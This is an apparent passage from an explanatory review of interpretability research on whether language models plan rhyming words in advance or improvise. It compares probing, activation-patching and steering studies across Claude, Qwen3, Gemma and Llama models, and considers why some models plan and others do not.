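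The networks might also have needed more training, or a different kind, before a general method could replace the heuristics. For Othello, a commenter proposed training a narrower network on a smaller but more varied set of games to see whether the network would grok. None of these studies tried this. The heuristics make so few errors that an exact rule could hardly improve accuracy, so the pressure to switch would have to come almost entirely from a bias toward simplicity.

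In arithmetic, Pythia-6.9B did not switch away from heuristics during ordinary training, and Llama3-70B uses them too, so greater size alone does not remove them. Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether stronger regularization would help. The reply has been properly tested only for orbits, where Liu and colleagues changed the training and got networks that encode ellipses or forces. They got a precise version of Newton's force only by limiting the input to the last two positions, not by training for longer or penalizing complexity.

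## Rhyming verse: language models that choose a word in advance

A language model writes a word or a fragment of a word at a time, and its training doesn't explicitly require it to choose a word before that word is due. Rhyming verse is a good test of whether it does so anyway, because the last word of a line constrains every word before it. Suppose a couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could improvise, writing whatever follows naturally and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, where perhaps no rhyming word makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing words that lead to it.

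A model that improvises often finds a word that fits, so a good rhyme doesn't show whether the model chose the word in advance. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, mostly at the line break, the last position before the second line. The model keeps its activations for every earlier position, and later forward passes can read them through attention, so a word picked at the line break can influence the whole next line.

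### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the carrot couplet. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a second network that approximates part of the model's computation. Its features are mostly inactive, and they often respond to something recognizable, such as a particular word.

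Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, because features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. The "rabbit" features then helped produce the last word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They also activated features for comparisons, which led to the word "like" in the middle of the line.

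When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing both words and injecting a feature for "green", found in another poem, changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

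This is strong evidence that the model can choose a word early and write towards it, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features or the model may have improvised. The injection test doesn't help distinguish these possibilities, because it shows how the model uses a planned word that the researchers supply.

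### A rhyme that most models store but don't use

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on the same model, so later work has used models with public parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 such models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers first trained probes to predict the rhyming word a model would later write, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe should predict it more accurately from there than from the first word of the second line. This advantage for the line break grew with scale in all three model families tested. In Gemma-3, the largest advantage at any layer rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3,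 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

Activation patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on the first version, inserted activations from the second, and counted how often the line the model wrote next rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of patching every layer at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

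| Model | Rhyme redirected by patching the last word | Rhyme redirected by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The middle column is unsurprising because patching every layer at the last word is much like replacing that word in the prompt, and a model that improvises would follow the new word too. Patching at the line break does test for planning, and Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models to pass. The others attend to the rhyme word itself while they write. Attention may simply have copied the information at their line breaks from the word before, and later parts of the model may not use it.

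In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word works in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, when patching the line break begins to work. Patching the line break at layer 33, the best single layer, redirected 63% of lines. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word, but patching only those three had almost no effect. Patching all five redirected 46% of lines. When the researchers let only information from the last word pass through the five heads, they redirected 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

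The 63% comes from only five pairs of first lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large for that variation to explain. But the experiment counts any word with the right sound as a success, so Gemma-3-27B could pass by storing only "rhymes with fear" until the end of the line, without choosing a word. That would be less than Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

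Very small models seem to plan even less. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. With Gemma 2 2B and one transcoder, injecting a word such as "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The line did not end in a rhyme, and a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

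Those injections might have failed because Jacopin chose the wrong features, so he also replaced the entire activation at the line break, which doesn't require choosing features. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed reliably enough for this test, the rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. The activations at the line break differed according to the rhyme word, but the model made almost no use of that difference when it reached the rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

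Results from probes can suggest planning outside verse too. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report what they call planning. They trained probes on activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a maths solution and which animal would appear in a story, all better than chance.

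Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, checked the animal result by patching. They paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the end of one prompt with those from the other. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories, and usually the animal didn't change. In one story, a small, curious fox runs into a garage. Many other animals could have done the same, so there was little need to choose a fox in advance.

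### Writing towards the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen define a plan as something that both causes a later word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it so that the later word fits (backward planning). A model that only stores a rhyme until the end of the line meets only the first condition.

They looked for both in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, beginning with a very short plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs to work out the noun before it picks the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Boosting them where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and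 8-billion-parameter models. In a similar test with numbers, the smaller models worked out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their failures did not always come from lacking the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The rhyme has little influence on how the larger models start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. Steering the activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time in the larger models, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time. The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

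To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had led up to that rhyme, it should have appeared more often after them, but it appeared about equally often after both.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their steering method is simpler. They average the activations over 85 first lines with the target rhyme, subtract the average for another rhyme, and add 1.5 times the difference at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

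That result has the same weakness as patching the last word. Steering worked mostly in the early layers at the rhyme word, where it may do little more than make the rest of the network process "pain" as if it were "sick". Maar and colleagues have better evidence for backward planning. They deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and gave the model the rest of that line without the first. Only the wording of the line could then lead the model to the original rhyme, and every model produced that rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate.

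The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could hide a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a shared topic might also produce a positive result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line about darkness is more likely than most to end in "light", whether or not the model chose that word beforehand. Because steering uses averages of whole lines, it could transfer the topic as well as the sound.

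Some of the wording clearly depends on the coming rhyme. After a first line about a brick house, Gemma2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick", but when steered it preferred "sun and rain". In four such examples, Maar and colleagues reproduced 59–93% of the steering's effect on this choice of words by patching two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the wording only near the end of the second line.

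Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in their largest models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active just before a phrase like "in the night". They think larger models may plan like this more reliably, but planning several words ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. Preparing a short phrase is also a much more limited form of planning than composing a whole line around its last word.

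Planning does not seem to be universal, although Maar and colleagues call it that. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same poem task where Claude plans. On programming problems, it switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next.

### Comparing possible endings

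Even the best example, Claude's choice of "rabbit" in advance, is only look-ahead. It would be search only if the model compared the lines that several possible endings lead to and chose the ending that gives the best line.

Claude had two candidate words active at once, and it used the second when researchers suppressed the first. But association is enough to explain the choice. The sound of "grab it" activates both "rabbit" and "habit", and the mention of a carrot makes "rabbit" the stronger candidate. The model could choose "rabbit" without representing any line that ends in either word. A similar doubt applies to the chess network, which scores moves in parallel.

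One way to decide would be to keep the carrot but make a line ending in "rabbit" harder to write, for instance by forbidding comparisons. If the model judges endings by how good a line they allow, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break, before it writes the next line. The published interventions on Claude changed which ending was active and observed the resulting line, so they don't show whether the model's choice of ending depends on how good a line it would allow.

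Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models represent more than the continuation they write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and found that these preserve information about correct continuations the models did not use. A search would need such information, but a model that simply stores which continuations are valid would also contain it.

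Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, shows how easily a probe can mislead here. If there are two options, a probe that predicts which one the model will choose can identify the other by elimination. Sion's own probe for unchosen paths had an accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A later version blocked the elimination shortcut and scored 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion points out that such failures don't show that the paths are absent from the model.

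The language-model behaviour most like search appears in a different design. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a transformer that reasons over many steps in its activations, without writing words, before it answers a multiple-choice question. They decoded its preferred answer at every step. The model spread its probability over several options, then settled on one, and in 32% of cases it later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in the cases with a switch. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the exploratory phase became 54% shorter.

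This fits the view that networks search when they can repeat their steps. It is unclear whether the model tests each option or gathers evidence until it favors one, which could also produce reversals. The model is also given the options in the question, while a poet has to think of them. When ordinary language models write verse, there is good evidence that a few look ahead, but almost none that any compare options by their consequences.

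### Why some models plan and others don't

Signs of planning increase with size in most of these studies, but size doesn't reliably predict whether a particular model uses its plan. Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme at its line break, but the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, so 27 billion parameters is not a threshold. Dong and colleagues' probes did better on larger models within each family, but the trend did not hold across families.

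The trend with scale can't isolate the effect of simplicity bias, because larger models have more capacity and developers often change the data and training along with the size. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) than in the same models before it, so training matters even at a fixed size. None of these studies compared models that plan with models that improvise on parameter norm, compressed size or local learning coefficient. They also didn't follow a model through pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, to see whether planning replaced something else.

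Hanna and Ameisen suggest an explanation that conflicts with the argument from compression. They argue that planning is hard to learn because a model must learn both to pick a target and to work back from it, and the second skill differs from one kind of text to another. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss. On this account, improvising is the simple solution, and larger models plan more because they have room for an extra mechanism.

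This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with what researchers know about the circuits. Qwen3 uses different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. If a preference for short descriptions had produced the planning, the tasks would probably share more of their mechanisms.

Pretraining may also put little pressure on models to plan. At each position, the model predicts the next word of an existing text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it receives a small penalty and continues from the correct word, so it never has to finish a sentence containing its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes. The effect of instruction tuning loosely fits this expectation, although Nainani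 and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B it refined existing planning rather than creating it.
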